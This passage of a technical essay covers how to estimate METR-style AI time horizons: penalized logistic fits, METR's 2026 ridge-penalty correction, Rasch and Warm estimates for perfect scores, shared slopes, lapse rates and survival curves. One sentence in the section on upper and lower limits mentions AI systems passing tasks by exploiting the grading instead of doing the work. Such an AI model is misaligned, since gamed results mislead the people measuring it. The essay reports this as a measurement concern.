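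In the last column, the Cauchy prior's flat line is higher than Firth's because the prior pulls less on the intercept. The difference between 91.7% and 99.2% is not evidence about the system. Summarising the posterior by its mean instead of its peak is worse, because the mean may not exist. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* gives the exact conditions for posterior means to exist under separation. With ten passes out of ten, the intercept has no posterior mean, because the likelihood levels off as the intercept grows and leaves the prior's tail, which is too heavy to have a mean.

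### METR's unintended penalty

Until 3 March 2026, METR's published time horizons contained a ridge penalty by mistake. The quantity METR intended to maximise for each system was its weighted log-likelihood. METR later explained that the code had in fact maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − b²

with C set to 10, where b is the slope per natural-log unit. C multiplies the log-likelihood, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. METR gives the formula only up to a constant factor, and the strength also depends on how the weights are scaled, so C = 10 can't be compared directly with the values of λ above.

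The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. It lowered the 50% thresholds of weak systems, raised those of strong systems, and had less effect on systems in between. It also generally lowered 80% thresholds.

The ten-task example reproduces this pattern. Because the intercept isn't penalized, the fitted chances of success must add up to the number of passes. A shallower curve lowers the chances on short tasks, so it has to raise them on long ones. A strong system has only a few long tasks to offset this drop, so the 50% crossing moves to longer tasks. Setting λ = 10 raises the 50% threshold from 45 minutes to 65 for the system that passes everything up to 32 minutes. For the mirror-image system, which passes only the four tasks up to 8 minutes, it lowers the 50% threshold from about 11 minutes to 8. The 80% threshold falls in both cases, to about 3 minutes for the stronger system and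 23 seconds for the weaker one, because a shallow curve needs much shorter tasks to reach 80%.

Correcting the mistake cut recent systems' 50% thresholds by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, added to the chart in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Earlier systems' 50% thresholds changed less than recent systems' did, but their 80% thresholds changed more. METR kept the penalty term in its code, set C to 100,000, and recorded the correction in the changelog of its time horizon page. The error also affected the apparent growth rate, because it raised the highest estimates more than the middle ones.

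A 20% change is small compared with the width of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, but it was a systematic error that shifted the estimates for all the strongest systems in the same direction. It went unnoticed for about a year, although the original paper had tested the regularization setting. Kwa and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings, with the regularization parameter between 0.01 and 0.2, and concluded that the trend was not sensitive to it. They never tried zero, so they did not compare their results with an unpenalized fit. They were also checking the growth trend and the date it implied for a one-month time horizon, and a trend can hold steady while individual thresholds shift. The test was reasonable in March 2025, when the strongest system had a threshold under two hours and the suite contained plenty of tasks it failed.

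### When a penalty is defensible

A ridge penalty that pulls the slope towards zero is hard to justify at any strength that affects the answer. It favours the assumption that task length doesn't matter, but the method only works if it does. METR reached the same view, and found that pulling each system's slope towards the average of all systems predicted held-out results better. A tiny ridge penalty is still useful for keeping bootstrap fits finite, if the analyst confirms that it has no effect on the main fit.

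Firth's method is a good default when a system has both passed and failed a fair number of tasks and the remaining concern is small-sample bias. It has no penalty strength to choose, and, as *Progression to the mean* (2026) notes, rescaling the predictors doesn't affect it. According to *Bring More Data!*, Firth's method is also more cost-effective than collecting extra observations until separation disappears. That advice doesn't carry over to a system near the ceiling, which needs longer tasks because more tasks of the same lengths would mostly add passes.

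The Cauchy prior makes sense when the analyst knows which slopes are plausible, for example from earlier systems on the same suite. Centring the prior on those slopes is then better than centring it on zero, and stating its scale per doubling keeps the scale from changing with the suite. An analyst could also put a prior directly on the logarithm of the threshold. This always gives an estimated range, even for a perfect score, but in that case the prior determines the upper end.

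Whichever method the analyst picks, the sensitivity analysis should vary the strength of the penalty. The analyst should refit with the penalty at zero, at a tenth of the chosen strength and at ten times it, record both thresholds each time, and report if the fit at zero fails. To vary Firth's penalty, the analyst can replace the ½ with another number. Puhr and colleagues cite a recommendation of 0.1, which would raise the flat line for ten passes from 91.7% to 98.1%.

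It also helps to express a prior's strength as a number of observations. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) did this for the Cauchy prior by comparing scales of 2.5, 5 and 10 with a practically flat scale of 10,000. In a medical dataset of 55 patients, the standard scale of 2.5 had a modest influence, equivalent to about two to six observations. A prior equivalent to that many observations would have a large influence on an estimate from only ten tasks.

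For a system near the ceiling, the size of a penalty is best compared with the number of failures. Firth's method adds one imaginary failure however large the suite is. If a system passes 225 of 228 tasks, with one attempt at each, the imaginary failure is under half a percent of the data but a quarter of the failures, counting itself.

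## How test scoring handles perfect and zero scores

Educational testers face the same problem whenever a student answers every question correctly. Unlike an analyst fitting a time horizon, they usually already know each question's difficulty and slope from earlier students' answers, so they only have to estimate the student's ability. With a single unknown, several methods give a finite estimate even for a perfect score.

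The same methods work for AI systems if the analyst knows the slope. Write s for the slope per doubling of human time, and define

ability θ = s log₂ h, difficulty of a task = s log₂ t

The logit of success is then ability minus difficulty, which is the Rasch model. Once the analyst has estimated the ability θ, the 50% threshold is h = 2^(θ/s).

### Why maximum likelihood fails

As in the earlier fits, maximum likelihood makes the expected number of passes equal the actual number:

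Σ Pᵢ = r

where Pᵢ is the chance of passing task i and r is the number of tasks passed. A perfect score therefore still requires infinite ability, and a score of zero requires an ability of minus infinity. Briggs, in *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*, shows this with 1,500 students who took a 31-question mathematics test in Colorado. Two students had perfect scores and one scored zero, and the software returned infinite abilities for all three.

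The equation uses only the total score, so the threshold doesn't depend on which tasks the system failed. With a slope of 0.6, any system that passes nine of the ten tasks gets a threshold of about 15 hours. That includes the system that failed only the 8-minute task, which got a threshold of 0.7 seconds when the slope was free. For the system that failed the 4-, 32- and 128-minute tasks, fixing the slope lowers the threshold from 30,000 years to about 110 minutes.

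A task can also have a perfect score, when every system passes it. If the analyst estimates difficulties from the results, the best-fitting difficulty for that task is infinitely low. Every system's chance of passing is then 100% whatever its ability, so the task doesn't help separate strong systems from weak ones. A task that every system fails doesn't help either, because its best-fitting difficulty is infinitely high.

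Winsteps' *Extreme scores*, a help page for a widely used Rasch program, explains that the program drops tasks and respondents with perfect or zero scores before estimating anything, and that this can leave others with perfect or zero scores, which are then dropped too. Suppose three systems attempt ten tasks. They pass every task up to 8, 32 and 128 minutes long, respectively, and fail every longer one. The program drops the four tasks that all three passed and the two that all three failed. On the remaining four tasks, the weakest system has failed everything and the strongest has passed everything, so the program drops both systems. Only the middle system remains, so each remaining task now has a perfect or zero score and is dropped, leaving no data to estimate from.

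METR's method avoids this because it sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long the task takes humans. A pass on a 512-minute task therefore counts as evidence of a high threshold even if every other system passed that task too.

### Warm's weighted likelihood

Maximum likelihood has a milder fault on ordinary scores, which is that it places strong respondents slightly too high and weak ones slightly too low. Thomas Warm proposed a correction in 1989. In the Rasch model, Warm's estimate is the ability that satisfies

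r + J/(2I) = Σ Pᵢ

where

I = Σ Pᵢ(1−Pᵢ)

J = Σ Pᵢ(1−Pᵢ)(1−2Pᵢ)

The only difference from maximum likelihood is the term J/(2I), which adjusts the score before the analyst matches it to an ability. When most tasks are easy for the system, J is negative and the adjusted score is lower than the actual score.

Warm's method is Firth's penalty applied to a single coefficient. The derivative of Pᵢ(1−Pᵢ) with respect to ability is Pᵢ(1−Pᵢ)(1−2Pᵢ), so J is the derivative of I, and J/(2I) is the derivative of ½ log I. Solving Warm's equation therefore maximises the log-likelihood plus ½ log I. Magis and Raîche (2012), in *On the Relationships Between Jeffreys Modal and Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability*, show that the two methods give different estimates when respondents can pass by guessing. Firth's estimate is then always higher, although the difference is close to zero for very able respondents.

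A perfect score now has a finite solution. As ability increases, the expected score on the right approaches 10 and the adjusted score on the left approaches 9.5. The right side starts below the left and ends above it, so the two sides are equal at some finite ability. The table gives the solutions for the running example, whose longest task takes about 8.5 hours.

| Slope per doubling | Adjusted score for ten passes | 50% threshold, ten passes | 50% threshold, ten failures |
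|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58 | 218 hours | 2.3 seconds |
| 0.6 | 9.60 | 54 hours | 9.4 seconds |
| 1.2 | 9.66 | 17.5 hours | 29 seconds |

Every row has the same ten passes, but the threshold varies by a factor of more than 12. In logits, the three estimates are fairly close, at 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 above the difficulty of the longest task. Dividing these distances by the slope converts them into doublings of human time, giving 4.7, 2.7 and 1.0 doublings beyond 8.5 hours. The slope therefore affects the threshold far more than the details of Warm's correction do.

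The estimated threshold also depends on the number of attempts. If the system attempted every task twice and passed all twenty times, the estimate at a slope of 0.6 would rise from 54 hours to about 114. Most of that increase would be unjustified, because repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. METR avoids the increase by fitting the share of attempts passed on each task.

Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, checked how well Warm's method removes bias on a test of 25 questions with difficulties 0.2 logits apart. Linacre calculated the average estimate exactly, over all 33.5 million possible answer patterns, and found that the correction worked well across ordinary scores. The correction was never larger than 0.23 logits, less than half the standard error. But Linacre used a different rule for perfect and zero scores,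 so the check provides little evidence about Warm's estimate at the scores where an analyst of AI systems would need it most.

### Adjusting the score directly

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fraction of a point from a perfect score and then apply maximum likelihood as usual. Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment* lists 0.3 points as the usual choice and 0.1 to 0.5 as the reasonable range. In the running example with a slope of 0.6, subtracting 0.5 points gives a threshold of about 40 hours, 0.3 points gives 77 hours, and 0.1 points gives 295 hours. With a slope of 1.2, the same range of adjustments gives 13 to 38 hours.

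*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight ways to choose a finite ability estimate for a perfect or zero score and calls most of the differences between them "hair-splitting". That is fair for students, because testers report their ability in logits or a linear conversion of logits. The time horizon grows exponentially with ability, so the same differences can change a threshold by a factor of several.

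Wright's rule of thumb is to place the estimate for a perfect score 1.0 to 1.2 logits above the estimate for a score one point lower, and to demand a convincing justification for any larger gap. At a slope of 0.6, nine passes give an estimate of about 15 hours, so the rule puts ten passes between 47 and 60 hours. Warm's estimate of 54 hours is within that range. At a slope of 1.2, the rule gives 13 to 15 hours, a little below Warm's 17.5.

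All eight methods assume, as Wright states openly, that whoever gave the test believed it was relevant to the person taking it, so a perfect score probably means an ability just beyond the test's range. A teacher who chooses a test for a class has grounds for that belief. But METR gives much the same suite to each new system because longer tasks are scarce, and the newest systems may be far beyond the suite's range.

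### Using a population prior

Testers can also use a prior that describes the population of students, usually a normal distribution, and report the peak of the posterior distribution (the posterior mode) or its average (the posterior mean). With a normal prior, both are finite for a perfect score, because the prior eventually falls towards zero faster than the likelihood rises as ability increases.

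The drawback of using the posterior mean is shrinkage, which means that every estimate moves towards the population average, and the extreme ones move furthest. In Briggs's Colorado data, the estimated abilities had a standard deviation of 1.16 under maximum likelihood, leaving out the three infinite values, and 0.92 with the posterior mean. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99, so the ranking of students hardly changed.

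When a system scores ten out of ten, the estimated threshold depends heavily on the width of the prior. Suppose the slope is 0.6 and the prior for the log threshold is centred on 64 minutes.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Range holding about 95% of the prior | Posterior mode | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 doublings | 4 minutes to 17 hours | 9.6 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 4 doublings | 15 seconds to 273 hours | 37 hours | 58 hours |

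The means here are averages on the log scale, converted back to hours. Warm's estimate also involves a prior, but the tasks determine it. Magis and Raîche call this prior "test-driven" because it puts the most weight on the abilities that the test measures best.

A population prior makes sense for students because each new student comes from roughly the same population as earlier ones. *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model*, which concerns a questionnaire about people's capacity for work, also truncates the prior so that every score falls within a fixed interval. It justifies this by treating scoring as placing a person within a model already fitted to other people. That reasoning fits a new leading AI system poorly, because its developers built it to outperform earlier systems. A prior based on those systems would pull its estimated threshold down towards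 theirs. An analyst could instead centre the prior on the value that past growth predicts for the system's release date, but the estimate would then partly repeat the trend the analyst wanted to test.

### Highest and lowest reportable scores

Large testing programmes often avoid the problem by setting limits in advance. Smarter Balanced (2026), a consortium whose tests many US states use, publishes a highest and a lowest obtainable score for each subject and grade, such as 2621 and 2189 for third-grade mathematics. A student who answers everything correctly can receive the highest score, or the scorer can take half a point off the question with the shallowest slope and estimate ability from the adjusted responses. Member states may abolish the limits or set their own, as long as no more than 2% of students fall beyond either one. Where limits apply, the consortium also keeps the uncapped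 ability estimate.

A cap does schools little harm because it rarely affects the decisions they make from scores. The top achievement level in third-grade mathematics begins at 2501, so a student at the 2621 limit is well within it, and schools don't need to know how much higher the student might have scored. The 2% rule also ensures that the cap affects few students.

METR's notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable serves a similar purpose. But the few systems it covers are the most capable, which attract the most interest, and people read the chart to see how far ahead they are. Plotting them all at 16 hours would make progress appear to have stopped. Such a limit is useful only if the chart marks those systems as beyond it.

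### Test information

The quantity I in Warm's equation is the test information. It measures how precisely a set of tasks can locate a given ability, and the standard error of the estimated ability is approximately 1/√I. Dividing by the slope gives the standard error of the log threshold in doublings:

standard error = 1/(s√I)

Each task contributes P(1−P) to I. This contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the system has a 50% chance of passing, and shrinks towards zero as the result becomes more predictable. For a system with a 34-hour threshold and a slope of 0.6, the 512-minute task provides about 130 times as much information as the one-minute task, so adding short tasks barely helps.

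Information depends only on the tasks, the slope and the system's ability, so an analyst can calculate it before running any attempts. The table gives the standard error for the ten tasks in the running example.

| 50% threshold | Standard error, slope 0.6 (doublings) | Standard error, slope 1.2 (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 minutes (middle of the range) | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 8.5 hours (longest task) | 1.7 | 1.1 |
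| 34 hours | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 137 hours | 3.9 | 7.7 |

A steep slope makes the estimate more precise when the threshold is within the range of the tasks, because results change quickly around the threshold, but less precise when it is beyond the longest task. A system with a steep slope is almost certain to pass all ten tasks once its threshold is well past 8.5 hours, so its results can't be used to tell how far past it is. Far beyond the longest task, each doubling of the threshold removes about 45% of the remaining information at a slope of 0.6, and about 70% at a slope of 1.2.

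Even these standard errors give a misleading interval for a perfect score. Warm's estimate of 54 hours at a slope of 0.6 has a standard error of 2.8 doublings, which would give a 95% interval from about 1.2 hours to 2,460 hours. The lower end is too low, because a system with a 1.2-hour threshold would pass all ten tasks only 0.3% of the time. The upper end is unjustified, because ten passes support a lower bound but can't rule out any threshold above 2,460 hours. Smarter Balanced caps its reported standard errors at 2.5 units of ability, which keeps the numbers manageable but doesn't make the scores more precise.

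### Borrowing the slope from other systems

Every threshold for a perfect score in this section required a slope from outside the system's own results. If a system passes every task, its results can't show how steeply its pass rate would fall on harder ones. The obvious source for the slope is other systems that attempted the same tasks and failed some of them. The analyst can estimate one shared slope from all the systems and a separate threshold for each.

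METR tested this in its March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices. For each pairing of a system and a task family, it refitted the curve without that system's attempts on the family, then predicted the missing results. Predictions kept improving as METR pulled the systems' separate slopes harder towards their average, so it tried the limiting case of a single shared slope. That version predicted held-out results better than every alternative METR tried, including several with differently shaped curves, on both squared error and log-likelihood. METR concluded that estimating a separate slope for each system adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

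The choice between a shared slope and separate slopes had a large effect on the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, then the system nearest the suite's ceiling. METR's published figures imply that sharing the slope lowers its 50% threshold from 12 hours to about 8.4 and raises its 80% threshold from about 70 minutes to about 96. They also imply a shared slope of about 0.58 per doubling, compared with about 0.41 for Opus 4.6's own curve. In the running example, a similar change in slope, from 0.4 to 0.6, cut the threshold for ten passes from 218 hours to 54. The shared-slope estimate also seems less sensitive to errors in the human times. It fell by 6% when METR tried to correct for those errors, while the separate-slope estimate fell by 36%.

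At Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 systems. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, each with three weightings of the tasks, for 12 measures in all. The shared slope did better on 11 of them. The exception was a score that measures only how well the thresholds near 50% separate passes from failures, with every task weighted equally. This exception matters somewhat because the score directly tests the number that METR's chart shows, but the shared slope did better on the same score under the other two weightings.

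This is good evidence for sharing a slope when predicting results on tasks like those in METR's suite, but weaker evidence about thresholds beyond the suite. Both analyses used METR's data, so they are not independent. None of the held-out tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so neither analysis could test how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

One could also reasonably object that AI systems may truly differ in slope. One system might be dependable up to a certain task length and then fail quickly, while another makes occasional mistakes at every length but sometimes completes very long tasks. Fitting a shared slope rules out this difference by assumption. With a slope of 0.58 per doubling of task length, every system's 50% threshold is about 5.2 times its 80% threshold, so the two thresholds rank systems identically and the 80% threshold adds no information. Such a fit therefore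 can't show whether newer systems are becoming more dependable relative to their 50% threshold.

A shared slope predicts better on this suite because any real differences between systems' slopes are too small to outweigh the error in estimating each slope separately, so the slopes may still differ. The result is also an average over many systems, most with thresholds well inside the suite's range. If slopes change as systems become more capable, the change would matter most for the newest systems, whose few failures provide the least evidence of it. METR also didn't test the standard option in educational testing, which lets slopes differ between tasks instead of between respondents.

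For a system with a perfect score, an analyst can use the shared slope for the main estimate, then repeat the calculation with the shallowest and steepest slopes among capable systems that still fail a fair number of tasks. If the estimated threshold varies severalfold, as it did between slopes of 0.4 and 1.2, the range is more informative than any single value within it.

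## Choosing a curve that allows for failures on easy tasks and lucky passes

Even when systems share a slope, a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks far below the threshold and almost certain failure on tasks far above it. Real systems sometimes fail a two-minute task for reasons mostly unrelated to its length, such as a misread instruction or a faulty grading script. With a logistic curve, one such failure can shift the estimated threshold even when that threshold is hours longer than the task.

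### One failure on a two-minute task

Suppose a system attempts the ten tasks of the running example and fails only the 128-minute and 512-minute tasks. A second system has the same results, except that it also fails the 2-minute task.

| Failed tasks | Slope per doubling | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 512 minutes | 1.17 | 3.2 hours | 84 minutes |
| 2, 128 and 512 minutes | 0.21 | 7.5 hours | 5 minutes |

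The second system did worse on one task and no better on any other, yet its 50% threshold is more than twice as long. The first system's curve gives a 99.95% chance of passing the 2-minute task, so a failure there would lower the log-likelihood by 7.7. Maximum-likelihood fitting therefore flattens the curve until the predicted chance at 2 minutes is only 84%. The flatter curve falls more slowly on longer tasks, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

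The direction of the error depends on where the threshold lies. In the original ten-task example, adding a failure on a 2-minute task lowers the threshold from 92 minutes to about 62. The 80% threshold drops in both cases, here from 43 minutes to about 4.

METR demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in its March 2026 analysis. It changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass, which overstated the system's performance. The 50% threshold fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% threshold almost doubled, to over two hours. No other system's 50% threshold fell substantially. METR thinks this is probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of the task suite, so few results constrained the right-hand side of its curve.

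Even uncommon failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. In METR's example, the curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of easy tasks and the system achieves 90%. That difference is large enough to have this effect, even though most people would call both figures good performance.

### Upper and lower limits

Psychophysicists met this problem in experiments on perception, where people occasionally blink or press the wrong button on an obvious stimulus. They call these errors lapses, and they let the curve level off below 100%. They also let it level off above zero, because people can guess correctly. With both limits, the success curve becomes

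p = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−b(log m − log t)))

where λ is the lapse rate, γ is the chance of passing by guessing, and m is the task length at which the curve is halfway between its limits. The four-parameter model in item response theory has the same form, except that each test item has its own limits.

In 2001, Felix Wichmann and Jeremy Hill used simulated experiments to show that assuming a lapse rate of zero can seriously bias the estimated threshold and slope when observers do lapse. To avoid this, they estimated the lapse rate along with the other parameters but confined it to a narrow range of small values.

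An upper limit on the success probability helps only if it is low enough. For the system that failed the 2-, 128- and 512-minute tasks, a limit of 99.5% hardly changes the fit. The 50% threshold is about 7 hours and the 80% threshold is still near 5 minutes. A limit of 90% gives thresholds of 3.4 hours and 69 minutes, close to the estimates for the system that passed the 2-minute task. The system failed one of its seven tasks of up to 64 minutes, so a limit that allows for only one such failure in 200 does little to account for it.

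Ten results are too few to determine the right limit, though. Lowering it from 100% to 90% raises the log-likelihood only from −5.7 to −5.3, a small gain for an extra parameter. A larger suite gives a better estimate because a strong system attempts many tasks far below its threshold, and its failure rate on them estimates λ directly. The analyst should also read the failed attempts and fix or drop any task whose grading is broken.

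The lower limit matters most for multiple-choice questions. A system that guesses among four options passes 25% of the time, no matter how long a person would need to answer. A curve that must eventually fall to zero can fit this only by becoming too shallow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which estimates time horizons from existing benchmarks, adds a chance-accuracy parameter for this reason.

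With a lower limit, m is no longer the 50% threshold. For tasks with four answer options and no lapses, m is the task length at which success is 62.5%, halfway between the curve's limits. With a slope of 0.6, success reaches 50% at a task length 2.2 times as long as m. Analysts therefore need to say whether they are reporting m or the 50% threshold.

Guessing will rarely complete a long software task, but a system can pass one by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work. METR searches runs for such cases, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. For a system near the ceiling, this is better than adding a lower limit, γ, to the curve, because estimating γ requires tasks far beyond the system's threshold, and a suite it has nearly saturated has none.

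Even with a correct chance parameter, human time can stop predicting success near saturation. METR found this for the strongest systems on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It excludes systems whose slope is below 0.25 per doubling. METR proposed testing whether label noise, meaning wrong answers in the answer key, explains the

 result. If a system answers nearly everything correctly, most of its recorded failures will be on questions with wrong keys, which can be of any length.

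### METR's alternative curves

METR refitted its data with about a dozen methods to see how much the logistic shape affects the estimates. One method used the shared slope, which prevents failures on easy tasks from flattening a single system's curve. The others changed the shape of the curve or the way the fit penalizes errors.

- **An upper limit of 99.5%.** METR multiplied the logistic prediction by 0.995. Research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks between once in 100 and once in 200 attempts, inspired the number, but METR says it did not consider the exact value carefully. A variant of this method also allows for correlation between repeated attempts at the same task.
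- **A Cauchy curve.** This replaces the logistic formula with ½ + arctan(z)/π, where z falls in a straight line with log human time. It approaches 0 and 1 far more slowly. If the two curves share their 50% and 80% thresholds, the Cauchy curve predicts about 95% success where the logistic predicts 99.9%, so failures on easy tasks are less surprising. It makes passes on very long tasks less surprising too.
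- **A Weibull survival curve.** This comes from the study of how long things last before they fail. Unlike the logistic, it isn't symmetric around its 50% point.
- **Squared error.** METR kept the logistic or Cauchy curve but minimised the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates. A failure after a 99.9% prediction then costs about four times as much as one after a 50% prediction, compared with ten times as much under maximum likelihood.
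- **Local and monotone fits.** These assume no formula. One averages the success rate over tasks within a factor of two in length, and another (LOESS) fits short straight lines to nearby tasks. Neither has to fall as tasks get longer. Two more, a monotone spline and an isotonic fit, find a flexible curve that never rises.

For Opus 4.6, the estimated 50% threshold varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% threshold by a factor of about 2. Estimates for other systems generally varied less. For recent systems, most alternatives to the standard fit lowered the 50% threshold, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% threshold, by up to 100%. The differences are therefore more like a bias in the standard fit than random scatter. They are still smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which METR estimates is often a factor of two in each direction.

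The 99.5% limit had little effect here too. METR's published figures imply that it lowers Opus 4.6's 50% threshold from 12 hours to about 11.2 hours and raises its 80% threshold from about 70 minutes to about 77. Turning all the short failures into passes has a much larger effect. The most likely reason is that Opus 4.6 fails short tasks more often than once in 200 attempts, and a lower limit would allow for those extra failures. METR didn't report a fit with the limit estimated from the data.

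Held-out predictions don't identify a best shape. The shared-slope logistic did best, and the Weibull, LOESS, ordinary logistic and 99.5%-limit fits all did about equally well behind it. LOESS can also fail to give a threshold near the ceiling. When METR added noise to the human times to study its effect, some of the LOESS fits for Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian changed the horizontal axis instead. They fitted a spline that converts human time into difficulty for AI systems, so difficulty can rise faster over some stretches of the time scale than others. On their scale, progress from a 3-minute threshold to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

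### Reading the curve as survival

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why. Survival analysis offers a possible mechanism. It treats a task as a period that the system must get through without a fatal error, and calls the rate of such errors at each moment the hazard. Time is measured by how long the task takes a human, not by how long the system runs.

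Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, a constant hazard. A system then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, and its chance of success is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is both the half-life and the 50% threshold. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is what would happen if a task consisted of many steps in sequence, each with the same small chance of an error from which the system can't recover.

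The formula has one parameter, so the 50% threshold determines all the others. The 80% threshold is always 0.32 times the 50% threshold, and the 99% threshold is about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported a 50% threshold of 59 minutes and an 80% threshold of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the margin of error. He drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six systems and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic overall. He did not run a formal comparison, but called for one.

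Ord also noticed that people did not follow the constant-hazard pattern. In METR's data, human participants succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but it was still above 20%.

Hamilton (2026) found a constant hazard implausible, arguing that a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one, and fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. It adds one parameter, the shape κ:

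p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's curve. A shape below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on, so a system that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI systems and about 0.37 for people. A shape of 0.37 predicts 22% success for people at 12 hours, which fits Ord's observation. In 2026 Ord accepted the analysis and concluded that AI systems probably do not have a constant hazard after all.

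The next table compares the curves for a system with a 50% threshold of 8 hours. The Cauchy curve has the same 80% threshold as the logistic.

| Curve | Chance at 7.5 minutes | 80% threshold | Chance at 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 97% | 97 minutes | 14% |
| Cauchy | 91% | 97 minutes | 16% |
| Constant hazard | 99% | 155 minutes | 0.4% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 98% | 136 minutes | 1% |
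| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 94% | 73 minutes | 9% |

The curves are similar on short tasks, where analysts have plenty of data, but differ by a factor of about 40 at 64 hours, well beyond METR's longest task. Under a constant hazard, a single pass at 64 hours, even a lucky one, would be strong evidence that the threshold is longer than 8 hours. Under the logistic or Cauchy curve, the same pass would be only mildly surprising if the threshold were 8 hours.

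### Falling hazards or varied tasks

A falling success curve can't show what happens within a task, because each task in the data has only one length. Suppose a system has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within every task. It passes 71% of one-hour tasks, 55% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Treating these rates as a single survival curve implies a 29% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 9% chance of failing in the eighth, given no earlier failure. This apparent fall in the hazard comes entirely from mixing two kinds of task, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025.

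Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly a logistic curve in log human time if b is 1 or less, meaning a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling. Mixtures of tasks with rising hazards can produce it too. The same is true of a Weibull curve with a shape below 1, so Hamilton's estimates don't show that hazards fall within tasks. In a logistic fit, b is 1 or less whenever the 80% threshold is at most a quarter of the 50% threshold. Opus 4.6 meets this condition because its 80% threshold is about a tenth of its 50% threshold.

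Repeated attempts can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing one two-hour task of the same kind, since both require working for two hours without failing. If it rises, the two-hour task is harder. Comparing how often a system passes twice at one length with how often it passes once at double that length can distinguish the two cases, provided that repeated attempts are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

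Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards. The results suggested rising hazards for the leading systems. When Zhao compared only attempts made at different times, this was true of all five leading systems in the older of METR's two datasets, and of three of the five that allowed the comparison in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks from the newer dataset that METR had timed with people, none of the ten leading systems showed a clear rise.

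Another, deeper difficulty is that the test assumes the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked a similar assumption by giving a small open AI system, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. The system got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only in 573 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second system showed a larger drop.

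These were artificial puzzles, and METR's tasks may behave differently. But the results show that the same steps can be harder when they belong to a longer task, and analysts can't distinguish this effect from a hazard that rises during the task if they only have a pass or failure recorded at the end. Zhao suggests recording whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks that begin the same way but differ in length. Until such data exist, analysts can use a Weibull curve to describe success rates, but its shape parameter is weak evidence about whether AI systems recover from mistakes or accumulate them.

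### Why the 80% threshold depends more on the shape

Opus 4.6's 80% threshold is about 70 minutes, well inside the range of METR's tasks, while its 50% threshold is near the upper end. The 80% threshold still varied more between methods, because a logistic fit derives it from the 50% threshold and the slope rather than from tasks of around 70 minutes alone. It is 3.4 doublings below the 50% threshold at a slope of 0.41 and 2.4 doublings below at 0.58, so any failure that flattens the curve directly lowers the 80% threshold.

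As METR explained in its January note, a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If a system improves on tasks that it passes 20% of the time, the fitted curve can become shallower and its 80% threshold can fall. Lapses also affect the 80% threshold more than the 50% threshold. If a system fails 10% of tasks regardless of length, those failures account for half of the 20% failure rate at the 80% threshold, but only a fifth of the 50% failure rate at the 50% threshold. Variation in difficulty among tasks of equal length adds to the problem. Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that this variation puts METR's 80% thresholds off by an order of magnitude.

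At higher success levels, the threshold may not exist. If 2% of tasks are broken, even a perfect system can't exceed 98%, and METR notes that every system's 99% threshold would come out as zero. Measuring a 99% threshold would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled.

METR recommends a monotone spline on the logit scale for anyone who wants high-reliability thresholds and has a large enough benchmark. Its own suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. With a suite of that size, an analyst can still compare the fitted 80% threshold with the raw success rate on tasks of similar length. If the system passes 90% of attempts on those tasks, failures elsewhere are probably lowering the threshold, and the raw success rate is a better guide to the system's reliability at that length.

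## Measuring how long tasks take people

The human time for each task is either measured or estimated, and both kinds of figure can be several times too long or too short. A success curve is nonetheless fitted as if these times were exact. Times for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest systems, are usually estimates.

### Where the times come from

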